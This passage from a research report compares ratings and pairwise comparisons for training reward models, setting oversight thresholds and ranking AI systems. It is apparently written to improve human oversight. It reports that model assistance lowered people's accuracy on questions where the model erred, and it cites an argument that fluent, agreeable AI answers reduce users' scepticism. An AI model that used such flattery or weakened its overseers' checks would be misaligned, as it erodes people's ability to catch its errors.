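Wang and colleagues report the same problem. Their regression model's scores typically fall between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 and could be interpreted only by comparing them with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Annotators could reject both answers by choosing "Neither response is valid", but the researchers left those judgements out of the training data, so the reward model could not learn from them which answers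 were too poor to use.

Many oversight decisions concern one output at a time. For example, a company might release answers with a quality of 5 or higher, block those below 3 and send the rest to a specialist. To do this, it needs either scores with a known meaning or a fixed reference to compare each answer against.

Scores work only if the thresholds allow for the judge's bias. Suppose the company blocks answers that score below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. A judge who halves every distance from an average of 5 gives a 3 to an answer that deserves a 1, so this judge would never block anything. The right threshold for this judge is 5 + 0.5 × (3 − 5) = 4. To work that out, the company has to test the judge on answers of known quality. Leniency did no harm in training, but it also matters here, because one extra point on every score would release answers that should go to the specialist.

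Judges can compare each new answer with a fixed reference, which is an answer that only just meets the standard. The company might release a new answer if judges prefer it to the reference at least half the time. A judge's leniency and tendency to bunch scores together cancel out if they affect both answers equally. Someone still has to decide that the reference is good enough, but only once. But the method requires a suitable reference for every kind of task, and an AI judge that compares answers may favour the more assertive one. Researchers have not yet shown that comparing answers with a reference leads to safer decisions than scoring them.

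Two answers can get the same well-calibrated score but differ in how likely they are to be bad. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The uncertain tax judge and the confident cooking judge from the earlier example each hedge by the right amount and give an answer a 4. The chance that the answer deserves less than 3 is about 28% for tax and 13% for cooking. A company that wants to catch bad answers should therefore also record how sure the judge was, and send uncertain cases to a specialist even when their scores look acceptable.

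Rare failures cause a similar problem when a company evaluates a whole AI system. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of some text-generating models. Two measures that count differences from a reference text put most of the affected models near the bottom. The rankings based on pairwise comparisons and on a third measure, which matches sequences of letters, hardly changed. In a pairwise comparison, a bad output counts as one loss whether it is slightly worse or disastrous.

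Average scores can also hide rare failures. A system that earns a 6 on 95% of tasks and a 1 on the rest averages 5.75, ahead of a safer system that always earns a 5. Measuring the share of answers below a fixed standard would show the difference, but this again requires absolute judgements. Levtsov and Ustalov's experiment used automatic measures rather than human judges, but the same arithmetic applies to human ratings.

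Neither ratings nor rankings help if people prefer answers with the wrong qualities. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that user preferences are a poor guide to whether an AI system supports good oversight. Users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when those answers make them less sceptical. An overseer needs to ask about the property that matters, such as whether an answer's errors are easy to find, as well as which answer people prefer.

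### Scoring first and ranking the close cases

Several organisations collect both scores and comparisons, because scores show how good each item is and comparisons separate similar items. They need both largely because scores produce ties. In the Canadian grant programme, Tamblyn and colleagues found that reviewers had to break ties for around 30% of the applications they read.

*A new approach to grant review assessments* tested a combined design with a panel of 12 reviewers and 28 biomedical research proposals. Reviewers discussed and scored the proposals as usual, from 1 to 5 with one decimal place. They then saw the panel's average scores and listed the six proposals they most wanted to fund. Asking for only six kept the extra work small, and the agency expected to fund about three.

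The researchers merged the two kinds of judgement with a statistical model called Mallows-Binomial. It assumes each proposal has one hidden quality, which affects both its likely scores and its likely rank. The analyst then finds the qualities that make all the observed scores and rankings most probable. The model allows a reviewer's ranking to contradict their own scores, which happened often.

An invented example shows what combining scores and rankings adds. Sixteen judges score three proposals, with 0 as the best score, and the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 3. All sixteen rank the first proposal ahead of the second. The scores alone leave those two tied. The rankings alone give the order but don't show that the third proposal is far worse. The combined estimates are about 0.125, slightly above 0.125, and 0.75, which show both the order and the distances between proposals.

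On the real panel, the combined order was close to the order of the average scores. The rankings broke two ties and moved one proposal below three others with slightly worse scores. They had a larger effect on certainty, lowering the leading proposal's estimated chance of being the best from 99.7% based on scores alone to 57.6%, because reviewers disagreed about the top three. That could stop an agency from treating a small lead as decisive. The study can't show that the combined order was more accurate, because there was no independent record of which proposals were best.

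In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, Dery asks for comparisons only to break ties between scores. When a student in the university course described earlier gave a project the same score, from 1 to 5, as a previous one, the software asked which was better. If the new project won, the software asked the student to compare it with the next one up, until it lost or reached the top of the group with that score.

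The 244 students in the analysis answered an average of 6.5 to 14.6 such questions, depending on the session. That was 62% to 77% fewer than comparing every pair would have required. The reduction is smaller relative to an efficient sorting method, which needs at most 22 comparisons for ten projects. In sessions with ten projects, students averaged 10.6 to 13.9 questions, but they also gave ten scores, which a sort wouldn't provide.

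The software never asks students to compare projects with different scores. If a student gives an early project a 4 and a slightly worse one a 5 later on, the comparisons won't reveal the mistake. Developers using this method for AI outputs could reduce the problem by also comparing answers whose scores differ by one point. As noted earlier, GPT-5 usually picked the better of two answers it had scored equally, which suggests that comparing close cases would help AI judges as well.

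### Choosing the next judgement from the results so far

When there are too many items to judge each one thoroughly, an algorithm can decide which judgement to collect next. Goldberger and Rudi developed one that picks the best few items using thumbs up or down ratings and pairwise comparisons. They treat a thumbs up as a comparison with an invisible threshold, so a single model of latent quality can use both kinds of answer.

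A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings per candidate can quickly remove the weak ones, and comparisons can then rank those that remain. Starting with comparisons works poorly because most pairs are uninformative. For example, learning which of the two worst candidates is better does not help identify the best two.

The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations with 10 to 160 items. They assumed that ratings are right 75% of the time and comparisons 85% of the time, and that a comparison costs two or three times as much as a rating. The budget was enough for four ratings per item. With 40 items and comparisons at three times the cost of a rating, that budget would cover 160 ratings or 53 comparisons. Comparing all 780 pairs would cost almost 15 times the budget.

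When the task was to find the best two of those 40 items, the algorithm spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, without being told to, and later switched to comparisons between items close to the cutoff. Across all the settings, ratings alone lost between 1.3 and 16 times as much quality as both formats together. Comparisons alone worked about as well as both when a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating. When it used three times as much, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with both.

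A restricted version of the algorithm, which had to spend half the budget on ratings and then the other half on comparisons, did worse than the full algorithm in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. In the other two it did slightly better, by margins that could be due to chance. The restricted version still chose which items to judge, so the result doesn't show how well an organisation would do without the software.

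The simulation's comparisons are more accurate by design, so its results can't count as evidence that real comparisons are. Wrong assumptions about the judges can increase the loss. When the algorithm was set to a much lower accuracy than the simulated judges had, the loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than when it was set to their true accuracy. Most other mistaken assumptions did less harm.

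Goldberger and Rudi also designed the algorithm to ignore what ratings show about the average quality of the whole set, since that doesn't affect which items are best. But the average does matter when a decision has a minimum standard, because it affects whether any item is good enough. Ratings should therefore be more useful for such decisions than the simulation suggests, and it would make sense to save some ratings for the end to check the finalists.

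*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save money when ranking AI systems by choosing the prompts as well as the pairs of systems to compare. A sorting method selects two systems, and a language model predicts which prompts are likely to produce a clear preference between them. People then compare the systems' answers to those prompts. The approach gives less weight to judgements on prompts it selects unusually often, so the choice of prompts doesn't distort the result.

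After each judgement, the software updates two totals, one for the evidence in favour of each system. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of naming the wrong winner, collection stops when either total reaches 20 (1 divided by 0.05). In tests on several datasets, this method produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

### Which format suits which task

The table matches formats to common tasks. "Inferred" means the recommendation follows from the formulas or from related experiments, but no study cited here has tested it directly.

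| Task | Suitable format | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model to order answers | Comparisons that record how much better the winner is, with scores as well if possible | Tested on one matched dataset |
| Remove poor examples from training data | Scores with a defined meaning | Inferred; Wang and colleagues also recommend it |
| Find the best few of many items | Ratings first, then comparisons among the leaders | Simulated |
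| Separate items with equal scores | Comparisons of the tied items | Tested for effort and number of ties, but not for accuracy |
| Rank AI systems | Comparisons, plus a count of serious failures | Comparisons tested; the count inferred |
| Release, block or escalate an answer | Scores with tested thresholds, or comparison with a fixed reference | Inferred |
| Judge many long answers | Ratings, because each answer needs only one reading | Inferred |

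*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, makes a similar distinction for reward models. It recommends pointwise models when each answer needs its own score and pairwise models when the order of the answers matters more.

### The case for experiments on human supervision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, argues that researchers should study the people who supervise AI systems as carefully as the systems themselves. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished models, but know little about the psychology behind it. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgement that changes with context, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and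 too little expertise to check the work. A better question format could reduce bias and perhaps the problem of limited attention, but it can't make up for missing expertise.

AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, proposes experiments in which the AI system knows more than the people judging it, but researchers can establish the true quality of its outputs. One proposal is to give judgements more weight when the rater is more confident or when the rater's confidence has proved reliable. Others would test whether raters do better with more time or after discussing their preferences. The formulas above suggest that confidence would be especially useful for decisions with a threshold, where two equal scores can carry different risks.

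A large experiment shows why such changes need testing. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. But they made different mistakes, and on 12.7% of all the questions the people were right and the model was wrong.

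People were less useful as a check on AI models when the models helped them. On questions that the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they chose from a list of the model's suggested answers. When a different model divided the task into parts and filled in most of them, accuracy on the questions that model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the questions that the models got right, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed these drops. The conditions were not assigned in a way that proves the help caused them.

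This study doesn't compare rating with ranking, because its raters judged one item at a time. But its questions have reliable answers, so many of them would suit a direct test of the two formats. Researchers could randomly assign people either to score single outputs or to compare a correct output with an incorrect one, then train a reward model on each set of judgements. They could then count how many bad outputs each model ranks above good ones, and how many it scores above a fixed threshold.
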